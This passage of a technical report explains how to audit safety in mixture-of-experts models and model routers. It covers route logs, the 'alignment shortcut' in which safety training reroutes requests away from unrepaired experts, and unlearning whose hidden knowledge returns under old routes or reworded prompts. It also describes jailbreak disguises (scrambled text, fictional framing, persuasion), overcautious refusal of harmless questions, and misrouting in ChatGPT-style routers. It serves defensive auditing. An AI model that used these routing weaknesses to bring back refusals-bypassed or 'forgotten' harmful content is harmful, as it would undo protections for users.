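Finally, an auditor judges the whole answer, so a good answer doesn't show that every expert involved worked correctly. Another expert may have cancelled a bad output, or a later layer may have corrected it, and this might not happen with a different prompt. Herbst and colleagues warn against relying on descriptions of experts alone as a guarantee of safety, and the same caution applies to a record of which experts ran. Coverage measures are most useful for finding gaps in a set of tests. The evidence about safety comes from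 the answers, and its strength depends on how many the auditor checked and how well they represent the model's use.

### What access the auditor needs

An auditor who can only send prompts and read answers cannot calculate any of these measures. They can still estimate the model's failure rate and vary the subjects, languages and formats of the tests, but they won't know which experts the tests missed.

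With route logs from the developer, the auditor can count experts and routes and compare the tests with ordinary traffic. The logs must cover the answers as well as the prompts, because Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that routing during the prompt did not predict routing during the answer. Each token in Qwen3-30B-A3B involves 384 expert choices. At one byte per choice, logs for 10,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each would take about 3.8 gigabytes, which is easy to store. Gate scores would take more space, but the auditor needs them to find near ties between experts.

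Logs of real traffic can raise privacy problems. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick cite security research showing that a model's choice of experts can leak information about what a user wrote. A developer should therefore protect route logs as carefully as the conversations, or calculate the totals internally and let the auditor check the method.

An auditor who wants to remove experts, swap them or measure their outputs needs the model's weights or a developer willing to run the experiments. Open models can be studied with modest computing resources. Wang, Xu and colleagues analysed the routing of three models on the whole of MMLU in about 40 hours of processor time, using two A100 graphics processors. Removing each of 6,144 experts in turn and repeating a full set of tests would take far more processor time. An auditor could start with the experts that produce extreme outputs, those that few tests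 have reached, and those that ran unusually often in failed answers.

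## Checking whether safety training repaired the experts or only changed the routes

Developers usually teach a language model to refuse dangerous requests by training it further on examples of such requests paired with refusals. In a routed model, this training can reduce harmful answers either by changing the experts that would have produced them or by changing the gate so that it sends dangerous requests to other experts, which refuse. In the second case, the harmful experts remain in the model unrepaired, and ordinary tests no longer reach them.

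Suppose expert E fails on 20 percent of its inputs because it gives dangerous answers to some questions about drug doses. Safety training leaves E unchanged but changes the gate so that it sends 90 percent of those questions to expert A, which refuses them. The overall failure rate falls from 0.30 to 0.12 percent, and the failure rate in E's region falls from 20 to 2.4 percent. An auditor who sees only these figures would conclude that training had improved E.

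Changing the gate is sometimes the right fix, as in the earlier example where E kept receiving inputs that A should have handled. But here it works only if the gate detects dangerous questions however users word them, and it may stop working when someone changes the model.

### Restoring the old routes

In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this failure an alignment shortcut and test for it. They trained all the parameters of OLMoE to refuse disguised harmful requests. They then recorded which experts the original model used while reading each request, and forced the trained model to use the same ones. If training had repaired the experts, forcing the model back onto the old routes should have made little difference.

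The table shows the percentage of harmless answers, as judged by another language model. RASA is the training method that the paper proposes.

| Kind of disguise | Original model | All parameters trained | Same, old routes | RASA | RASA, old routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled text | 47 | 99 | 61 | 100 | 94 |
| Fictional framing | 10 | 100 | 54 | 100 | 96 |
| Persuasion | 24 | 100 | 55 | 100 | 96 |

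When all parameters were trained, restoring the old routes cancelled between half and three quarters of the improvement. The rest remained, so training had also repaired part of the model. The same test on Mixtral-8x7B produced a drop of about 40 percentage points.

The route logs fit this explanation. Liang and colleagues identified the experts that ran more often when a disguised request succeeded than when the model refused the plain version. After full training, these experts ran 15 to 18 percent less often on disguised requests, compared with about 5 to 7 percent after RASA. An auditor who looked only for experts that had stopped running entirely would have missed these drops.

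The contrast with RASA comes partly from how the test works. RASA hardly changed the routes, so restoring the original ones disturbed the model much less. Full training had moved the routes five to nine times as far as RASA did by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Forcing a model onto routes it no longer uses might also damage its answers for reasons unrelated to safety. A good control would force random route changes of the same size and check whether harmful answers increase as much.

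In a related comparison, full training also left OLMoE refusing between 72 and 100 percent of a set of harmless questions that only sound dangerous, compared with 17 percent for the original model. Some of the near-perfect safety scores may therefore come from refusing almost everything. More careful training might produce a smaller shortcut.

### The same shortcut in unlearning

Researchers had already found this problem in unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. In *SEUF*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained only the gates of Qwen1.5-MoE. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous topics fell from 42 to 25 percent, about the level of guessing. The model appeared to have forgotten the material, although its experts had not changed. The new routes also harmed its general performance, and accuracy on a general exam fell from 60 to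 30 percent.

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GRIP*, measured how far unlearning changes the routes. For each input, they compared the set of experts chosen before training with the set chosen afterwards:

$$J = \frac{\lvert S_{\text{before}} \cap S_{\text{after}}\rvert}{\lvert S_{\text{before}} \cup S_{\text{after}}\rvert}$$

The value is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they have no expert in common. Under Top-8 routing, two sets that share six experts contain ten different experts between them, so $J = 0.6$. Ordinary unlearning reduced the average to as little as 0.21, or roughly three shared experts out of eight, on material the model was supposed to keep.

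They then forced the model back onto its old routes for the questions it was supposed to have forgotten, and accuracy rose from 26 to 37 percent. Their method, GRIP, restricts how training can change the gate, which pushes training to change the experts instead. With GRIP, accuracy under the old routes rose only from 24 to 27 percent.

Some of the hidden knowledge could also be recovered without access to the gate. Changing only the form of the prompt raised accuracy to 37 or 38 percent after ordinary unlearning, and to 28 or 29 percent after GRIP. An auditor should therefore not dismiss a failure under old routes as unreachable by users.

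A developer can't prevent the shortcut just by freezing the gates' parameters. When Zhu and colleagues froze them, $J$ was still only 0.57. Each gate chooses experts based on the output of earlier layers, and training had changed those layers. Zhuang and colleagues also saw routes shift while the gates' parameters stayed fixed.

### Repairing experts while the routing stays fixed

RASA separates the training of experts from the training of the gate. It starts with pairs of requests that have the same harmful aim: a plain version that the model refuses and a disguised version that it answers. For each expert $e$, it calculates

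$$\Delta_e = P(e \text{ runs} \mid \text{disguised}) - P(e \text{ runs} \mid \text{plain})$$

It then repeats two steps for three rounds:

1. Hold the gate fixed and train only the experts with the largest $\Delta_e$ to refuse the disguised requests.
2. Hold the experts fixed and train the gate to route disguised requests more like plain ones.

In the first step, training can't change the gate's parameters, so any improvement has to come from the selected experts. The second step guards against disguised prompts that are routed to experts the first step did not repair.

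Liang and colleagues tested whether the selected experts caused the improvement. Restoring those experts' original parameters in the repaired OLMoE cut the share of harmless answers from 100 to 31 percent, while restoring the same number of randomly chosen experts cut it only to 92 percent. Copying the repaired experts into the original model raised the share from 10 to 74 percent.

These tests show where RASA made the repair, which may not be where the original fault was. RASA trained only the selected experts, so undoing that training should undo much of its effect. When Liang and colleagues trained randomly chosen experts instead, OLMoE did just as well against the kind of disguise used in training, but it refused 22 to 72 percentage points more of the harmless questions than it did with RASA. Choosing the experts by $\Delta_e$ seems to have mattered more for avoiding needless refusals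 than for stopping harmful answers.

RASA's selection was also too broad to isolate a handful of bad experts. Over all the training batches, it selected 234 to 265 of OLMoE's 1,024 experts, depending on the disguise. Between 86 and 96 percent of them were in the first four layers, which have only 256 experts, so RASA selected at least 79 percent of the experts in those layers at some point. When Liang and colleagues averaged $\Delta_e$ over all batches before choosing, the top experts were spread almost evenly across the model's 16 layers.

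The repaired model gave harmless answers only 20 percent of the time against an automated opponent that adapted over several turns of conversation. A version trained on whole conversations reached 45 to 55 percent. Liang and colleagues could not tell whether the remaining failures came from the routes or from incompletely repaired experts.

### Spreading safety over more experts

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *MESA* that refusals depend on a small group of experts, so a model becomes unsafe when a request is not routed to those experts. Their method trains more experts to refuse and adjusts the gate to use them. It favours experts that run fairly often, because changing the least-used ones did the most damage to general ability.

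On the WildJailbreak set of jailbreaks, MESA raised the proportion of safe answers from 43 to 91 percent in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and from 75 to 98 percent in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Training only the gates raised the proportions to 60 and 84 percent. Rerouting therefore helped even when the experts stayed the same, but training both gates and experts worked better. Ordinary training on the same data reduced DeepSeek-V2-Lite's score on school mathematics problems from 56 to 16 percent, while MESA raised it to 66 percent. However, MESA lowered the larger model's score on one programming test from 76 to 69 percent.

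Sun and colleagues also disabled experts and measured how much safety the model lost. Disabling the experts most active on harmful requests usually reduced safety more than disabling random ones, and models trained with MESA usually lost less. But in Qwen3-30B-A3B, even disabling random experts caused substantial losses on a difficult set of jailbreaks, so its safety on those requests evidently did not depend only on a few experts.

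In a test that altered the routes of DeepSeek-V2-Lite to look for harmful answers, two models with all parameters trained produced none, the same result as the model trained with MESA. A third fully trained model, which used reinforcement learning, failed on 23 percent of requests. These results don't contradict those of Liang and colleagues, who used different models, training data and route changes. Together, the two studies suggest that full training can, but does not always, produce the shortcut, so an auditor has to test the particular model.

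Another option is to apply safety training only to the shared experts, which run for every token regardless of the gate's choices. Every ordinary test then exercises the repair. Meng, Hindriks and colleagues (2026) did this in *SEAL* by adding parameters equal to at most 0.25 percent of the model. This lowered the success rate of attacks by up to 60 percent, and average performance on five general tests fell by no more than 1.4 percent. But the other experts keep their faults, and the model is safe only if the shared experts outweigh them. Some models, including Mixtral, have no shared experts.

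### Whether harmful prompts take different routes

A gate can route dangerous requests to particular experts only if it can distinguish them from other requests. The results of two studies seem to conflict on whether it can.

In *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts*, Siddiky (2026) ran 10 harmful and 10 harmless prompts through Mixtral-8x7B. The busiest 174 of the model's 256 experts accounted for 80 percent of routing on the harmful prompts, compared with the busiest 176 on the harmless prompts. If routing were perfectly even, reaching 80 percent would take 205 experts, so both groups of prompts used the experts broadly.

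Those figures show how many experts the prompts used, not which ones. Suppose one group of inputs sends 50, 30, 15, 4 and 1 percent of its traffic to experts A to E, and another sends them 1, 4, 15, 30 and 50 percent. In both groups, the two busiest experts handle 80 percent of the traffic, but they are A and B in the first group and D and E in the second.

Siddiky's other comparisons found differences between harmful and harmless prompts. Only three experts were among the ten busiest for both groups. Of the 256 experts, 22 leaned clearly towards harmless prompts and 18 towards harmful ones. Each group had ten prompts, so some of those 40 experts may have leaned one way by chance, especially as Siddiky set the threshold after inspecting the scores. Shuffling the "harmful" and "harmless" labels, as in the check for clusterwise regression, would show how many experts pass the threshold by chance.

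Lv and colleagues separated harmful from harmless requests much more clearly with RouteScan, their detector based on expert workloads. Its rankings were right more than 91 percent of the time on unfamiliar harmful requests, and 99.9 percent of the time in the best case. But the two groups largely overlapped in a plot made without the labels. They separated only when the researchers used the labels to find the combination of workloads that best distinguished them.

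Many small differences can add up in this way. Suppose the average workload in each of 50 experts is 0.3 standard deviations higher for harmful requests than for harmless ones. Ranking requests by one expert's workload would place a harmful request above a harmless one only 58 percent of the time. If the workloads are independent and normally distributed, their sum separates the groups by $0.3\sqrt{50} \approx 2.1$ standard deviations, and the ranking is right 93 percent of the time. Real workloads are not independent, but a detector can still combine signals that are too weak to be obvious in any single expert. Twenty prompts are too few to learn such a combination reliably.

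The studies also used different models. Lv and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Qwen1.5-MoE, GPT-OSS-20B and OLMoE, but not Mixtral. They made their harmless prompts by replacing the dangerous words in the harmful ones, which kept the phrasing but often changed the topic as well as the intent. RouteScan may therefore partly detect vocabulary, and a high score does not prove that the gate responds to harmful intent.

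In two experiments, Siddiky also switched off small sets of experts and counted how many of 100 harmful prompts the model refused. Refusals fell from 24 to 14 in one experiment and from 34 to 22 in the other. This is weak evidence that those experts support refusal, because the unaltered model's counts differed by ten between the two experiments, about as much as the drops, and Siddiky did not report a comparison with randomly chosen experts.

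### Comparing routes before and after training

To find out whether safety training took the shortcut, an auditor needs both versions of the model, or a developer willing to run the tests on them. The comparison has five steps:

1. **Choose matched prompts.** The set should include harmful requests, harmless requests with similar wording, and ordinary traffic. Some of the harmful requests should use wordings that the developer did not use in training.
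2. **Log the routes of both versions on identical text.** After training, one version may refuse where the other complied, so their own answers would contain different tokens. The auditor can feed the same prompt and the same written answer to both.
3. **Measure the ordinary variation.** The auditor should run the old version twice, in different batches, because near ties can change routes even when nobody has changed the model.
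4. **Find the experts that lost harmful traffic.** The experts of interest are those whose share fell more on harmful requests than on harmless ones with similar wording.
5. **Force the new version onto the old routes and judge its answers.** The auditor should do the same with harmless requests, to see whether the forced routes damage answers in general.

Suppose an expert received 4 percent of a layer's routing on harmful requests before training and 3 percent afterwards, while its share on the matched harmless requests stayed at 4 percent. The expert has lost a quarter of its share on harmful requests, and it is a good one to investigate if two runs of the old version differ by only 0.1 percentage points. A similar fall on both kinds of request would more likely mean that training had changed the expert's general role.

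The last step matters most because changed routes are not themselves a failure; MESA, for example, changes the gate on purpose. If harmful answers return under the old routes while harmless requests still get good answers, the developer has probably left some experts unrepaired. If no harmful answers return, the new version may have repaired the experts, or the forced routes may not include the experts that matter. By the earlier calculation, 59 independent harmful requests without a harmful answer would rule out a harmful-answer rate above 5 percent under the old routes. A shortcut as large as the one in OLMoE would show up in far fewer requests.

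A model with unchanged routes is not necessarily safe either. Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, developed a training penalty that keeps the routes of harmful requests close to those in an earlier, safer version of the model. Keeping routes stable mostly preserves the model's earlier behavior, including its mistakes. When Liang and colleagues tried this method on OLMoE, the share of harmless answers to the three kinds of disguised request rose only from 47 to 53 percent, from 10 to 18 percent and from 24 to 30 percent.

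When the auditor finds an unrepaired expert, the developer can train it with the gate frozen. The auditor can then repeat the comparison with new requests, as after any repair, and should also count refusals of harmless questions, because a model that refuses everything would pass every test for harmful answers.

### Retesting after later changes

A model that passes these tests can become unsafe again when someone trains it for another purpose. Kim and colleagues trained three models further on 5,500 ordinary instructions, none chosen to be harmful. The models' routing of harmful requests drifted from that of the original models, and they gave more unsafe answers. The two changes were strongly correlated, but both grew as training continued, so the correlation alone does not show that the drift caused the unsafe answers.

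The experiments that penalized route changes are better evidence. When the new training data for OLMoE included some harmful examples, unsafe answers rose from 0 to 62 percent. With the penalty, they rose only to 5 percent, and the model learned its new task almost as well. A developer who adapts a model can therefore log the routes of a fixed set of harmful requests during training and investigate if they start to drift. The auditor still has to judge the answers, since some route changes are harmless.

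A model should also be tested again after changes made to save computing time. *SafeStart* (2026) describes a loss of safety from running fewer experts per token, and cites earlier work in which permanently compressing routed models also made them less safe. Removing a rarely used expert may not lower general benchmark scores, but if the gate had been sending dangerous requests to that expert because it refuses them, those requests will now go to other experts, perhaps including one that safety training never repaired. Deliberate changes to the routing can also weaken refusals.

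The auditor should therefore repeat the harmful requests and the route comparison after any further training, pruning, or change to the gate or the number of active experts. Further training requires a new audit even if the developer froze the gate, because the routes can still change. The auditor should keep the list of experts that safety training routed harmful requests away from, and check those experts first. If one of them starts to receive such requests again, the old failure may return even if the expert itself has not changed.

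## Testing systems that route requests among complete models

When a router sends each request to one complete model, an auditor can realistically test every model, because there are few of them and each produces its own answers. ChatGPT had four models behind its router when GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so 299 tests on each would total only 1,196. It is harder to find out which requests each model receives and what happens when the router sends a request to an unsuitable model.

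### What OpenAI has routed and tested

OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), describes a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that selects between them. The router chooses based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools, and any explicit request to think hard. OpenAI kept training it on data from use, such as when users switched models themselves. Once a user reached a usage limit, a mini version of each model took over.

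The safety evaluations in the system card give separate results for each model but don't report how often the router chose the right one. When OpenAI combined known jailbreaks with requests about non-violent crime, the fast model gave unsafe answers 6.6 percent of the time and the reasoning model 0.5 percent. On a hard set of health questions, the fast model scored 25.5 percent and the reasoning model 46.2 percent. ChatGPT's result depends on which requests go to which model, and it could be worse than the fast model's. If the two models failed on different jailbreak prompts, a router that always picked the failing model would produce unsafe answers to 7.1 percent of the prompts.

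OpenAI also tested the combined product. Some outside testers used ChatGPT itself, and two groups spent two weeks attacking it with malicious instructions hidden in content from connected services. Those two groups reported 47 findings, 10 of them notable. These tests can expose an unsafe answer whatever its cause, but they don't measure how often the router misroutes ordinary requests.

In September 2025 OpenAI announced, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, that it would soon route conversations showing acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. Later that month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reposted by Willison (2025) that OpenAI had begun testing such routing for sensitive and emotional topics. The system decides message by message, and any switch is temporary. According to The Decoder, users identified a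 dedicated model for these messages, "gpt-5-chat-safety".

A good answer from the stricter model helps only if the system detects the distress. Suppose it detects 90 percent of messages that show distress, and its misses are independent. In a conversation with five such messages, the default model has a 41 percent chance of answering at least one. The default model therefore needs its own tests on sensitive conversations. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) provides some, comparing the default model of 15 August with an update from 3 October. OpenAI credits the update with reducing unsatisfactory responses in this area by 65 to 80 percent. An auditor would also want to know how many sensitive messages the router misses.

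During 2026 OpenAI moved part of the routing decision to the user. With GPT-5.5, ChatGPT still chose between the fast and reasoning models when a user selected Instant, the fast option, and OpenAI noted on a help page that ChatGPT might not show a brief switch. By GPT-6, OpenAI had stopped Instant from switching to more thinking for complex requests on its Plus and Pro plans, but ChatGPT could still switch automatically for safety. A mistake in that remaining automatic choice could do serious harm. The model behind a setting also depends on the plan. When GPT-6 came out, OpenAI used GPT-6 Sol for Instant on paid plans and GPT-5.6 Luna on the Free and Go plans.

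OpenAI has continued to publish results for single models. In the March 2026 system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534 percent of the model's outputs would comply with its harassment policy, before counting other safeguards. The estimate used the mix of conversations that an earlier Thinking model, GPT-5.2, had received. That mix is closer to real use than a fixed list of difficult prompts, but it leaves out requests that went to other models and could change if the routing changes.

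### The cross-test table

Suppose a product has a strong model for hard requests and a cheap one for easy requests, and a fifth of its traffic is hard. The auditor labels a sample of requests as hard or easy without seeing the router's choices, then runs each request through both models and through the product. The failure rates might be:

| | Hard requests | Easy requests |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model alone | 0.5% | 0.3% |
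| Cheap model alone | 10% | 0.5% |
| Combined product | 1.45% | 0.5% |

A developer who tests each model only on its own kind of request will find two failure rates of 0.5 percent. But the router sends a tenth of the hard requests to the cheap model, so the product's failure rate on hard requests is

$$0.9 \times 0.005 + 0.1 \times 0.10 = 0.0145$$

This is nearly three times the strong model's rate. The misrouted requests contribute 1 of the 1.45 percentage points, or over two thirds of the failures. Perfect routing would reduce the rate to 0.5 percent rather than 0.45, because the strong model would also have failed on a few of those requests.

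Testing each model on the traffic it receives would barely reveal the problem. Out of 1,000 requests, the cheap model gets 800 easy ones and 20 hard ones. It fails on about 6 of these 820, or 0.73 percent, because so few of them are hard. That is close to the 0.69 percent failure rate of the whole product. The auditor therefore has to report results by type of request as well as by model.

The auditor also can't fill in the bottom row by calculation alone, because the formula assumes that the misrouted requests are typical hard ones. If the router mostly misroutes hard requests that the cheap model can handle, and that model fails on only 4 percent of them, the product fails on 0.85 percent of hard requests. If the router mostly misroutes hard requests that look simple, and the cheap model fails on 30 percent of them, the product fails on 3.45 percent.

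With 1,000 hard requests, the auditor can estimate a misrouted share of 10 percent to within about 2 points just by counting the router's choices. This requires a log of which model answered each request, which some commercial routers do not provide. If the share is too high, the developer can set the router to send doubtful requests to the strong model. Cutting the misrouted share from 10 to 1 percent would lower the failure rate on hard requests to about 0.6 percent. More easy requests would then go to the strong model, which in this example costs money but does no harm.

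### How accurate routers are

Most research on model routers measures whether the chosen model answers correctly but does not measure harm separately. In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 21 routing methods on five sets of questions against an oracle, an imaginary router that always picks a model with the right answer if there is one. The best configurations scored 10.6 to 29.4 percentage points below the oracle. The top five methods differed by only 0.22 points on average, so replacing one good method with another would probably change little. Training eight routers on about 300,000 questions, with larger text encoders and more thorough fine-tuning, raised their accuracy by an average of 1.24 points.

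Part of the oracle's advantage could come from lucky answers. To check this on one set of questions, Lu, Zhang and colleagues took ten answers from each model and used the majority answer. The oracle's accuracy fell only from 82.7 to 81.7 percent, so luck explains little of the gap on those questions.

Most of the gap came from questions that few models answered correctly. In RouterBench, a public collection with 11 models, these were 13 percent of the questions but accounted for 64 percent of the gap. The routers seemed to learn which models are good in general, but not which would succeed on a particular question. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness with 20 small models. When at most three of them had the right answer, two leading routers chose a correct model only 23 to 25 percent of the time, compared with at most 15 percent for a random pick.

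These routers often failed by choosing a generally strong model when a less obvious one would have succeeded. A company that sets its router to save money may see more of a different mistake, sending hard requests to cheap models. In either case, as with fitted predictors, the auditor should compare the product with a single model, here the best one in the pool. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that several recent routers, including the commercial service OpenRouter, did not reliably beat this baseline. In *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026), no router beat it on questions unlike the training data when cost was ignored. A router may still be worthwhile for its savings, but the audit should show how many additional failures come with them.

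*RouterArena* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 systems, including commercial ones, on 8,400 questions. Microsoft's Azure router, which chooses among OpenAI's models, correctly answered 93.3 percent of easy questions and 17.9 percent of hard ones, where "hard" meant that at most 4 of 42 models had answered correctly. GPT-5 scored 95.1 and 27.5 percent, but these scores probably don't measure ChatGPT's router. The researchers tested the commercial systems through their programming interfaces, where OpenAI gives developers direct access to the reasoning model. GPT-5's overall score of 74.0 percent also matches the one they list for GPT-5 as a single model. An auditor who tests through a developer interface could miss the router that ordinary users get.

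### Rewording a request

Two users may ask the same thing in different words and be sent to different models. Huot, Kaisers and Lapata (2026), in *When is Routing Meaningful?*, tested five kinds of changes to each question, which were typing errors, synonyms, different syntax, a full paraphrase, and added irrelevant text. A language model routing among RouterBench's 11 models kept its original choice 59 to 62 percent of the time, depending on the kind of change, compared with 9 percent for random choice. With a smaller pool of models selected because they behave differently, it kept its choice 66 to 74 percent of the time, though some of the increase may come from having fewer models to choose from.

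Another kind of router picks the model that did best on the most similar past questions. In a test with simulated specialists, each able to answer only in its own field, these routers were the most accurate on questions in their original wording, but their accuracy fell almost to that of random choice when the questions were reworded. Huot and colleagues expect real specialists to overlap more, which would make the drop smaller.

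Lu, Liu and colleagues also found low stability in both commercial and academic routers, but they had instructed a language model to distort the questions heavily. Ordinary rewording would probably change fewer routing choices. A change is also harmless if both models answer acceptably. In the example above, the auditor can reword each hard request several times and count how many versions go to the cheap model. If one common phrasing always sends hard requests there, people who use it face a failure rate of about 10 percent, even though the average is 1.45 percent.

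### Conversations that change models

When the router switches models during a conversation, the new model has to continue from answers it did not write. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect with nine models. One model wrote the early answers and another wrote only the last. The study compared this last answer with the one the second model produced when it had written all the earlier answers itself.

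In one test, each of three turns added new instructions on matters such as format and length, and the last answer had to satisfy all of them. The largest gain in success rate from switching models was 13 percentage points, when GPT-5-nano took over from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The largest loss was nearly 8 points, when Claude Haiku 4.5 took over from GPT-5-nano. Of the 72 pairings, 18 showed a statistically significant change, when three or four would be expected by chance. The second model seems to continue patterns already in the conversation, whether good or bad.

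Switching models during a conversation can change results even when all the models come from one company. Switching among three GPT-5 models hardly affected scores on questions about a passage of text, but on the instruction test GPT-5-nano scored about 10 points higher when it took over from either of the other two. Each pairing had only 200 conversations, and the tests did not cover safety, so an auditor cannot assume these figures hold for sensitive conversations.

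Khraishi and colleagues recommend replaying past conversations through a new model before using it for upgrades or fallbacks. An auditor can also replay conversations with the switch between models placed at different points. In *The Handoff Tax* (2026), one model answers the first $K$ turns and another answers the rest, while the user's messages stay identical. When routing lasts for a single message, as in ChatGPT, the auditor should also test the switch back to the default model. After another model's careful reply to someone in distress, the default model may keep to that reply's advice or contradict it.

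### Fallbacks and updates

A router may have to use another model when its first choice is busy or the user has reached a limit. Suppose that at peak times the strong model is unavailable for 5 percent of the hard requests that the router tries to send it. The cheap model then gets 14.5 percent of all hard requests, and the product's failure rate on them rises from 1.45 to about 1.9 percent. In a full outage of the strong model, the rate would be 10 percent. An auditor who tests with a new account at a quiet hour will not see these fallbacks, so the developer should provide a way to force each one.

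A customer's settings can have a similar effect. During the GPT-5.5 period, OpenAI let administrators of business workspaces redirect reasoning requests from the automatic router to a mini model. Two companies using the same product could therefore get answers from different models.

Updates can make an audit out of date without any visible change to the product. OpenAI described GPT-5's router as continuously trained, so the share of requests going to each model could change between announced releases. If the misrouted share in the example rose from 10 to 20 percent, the failure rate on hard requests would rise to 2.4 percent, even though neither model had changed. The company can detect such a shift by sending a fixed set of hard requests through the router every day and logging which model receives each one. With 300 requests, an increase of that size would be obvious. The company should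 also add fresh requests, in case the router learns from the fixed set.

Companies may also update only some of the models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, the GPT-6.2 update covered Instant and Thinking, while Pro stayed on GPT-6 Pro. After such an update, the auditor needs to repeat the tests of each new model on every type of request, then retest the combined product. The combined product needs retesting even if the router hasn't changed, because the router may have learned to choose between the old models. If a new cheap model failed more often on some requests, the router's old choices would be wrong for them.
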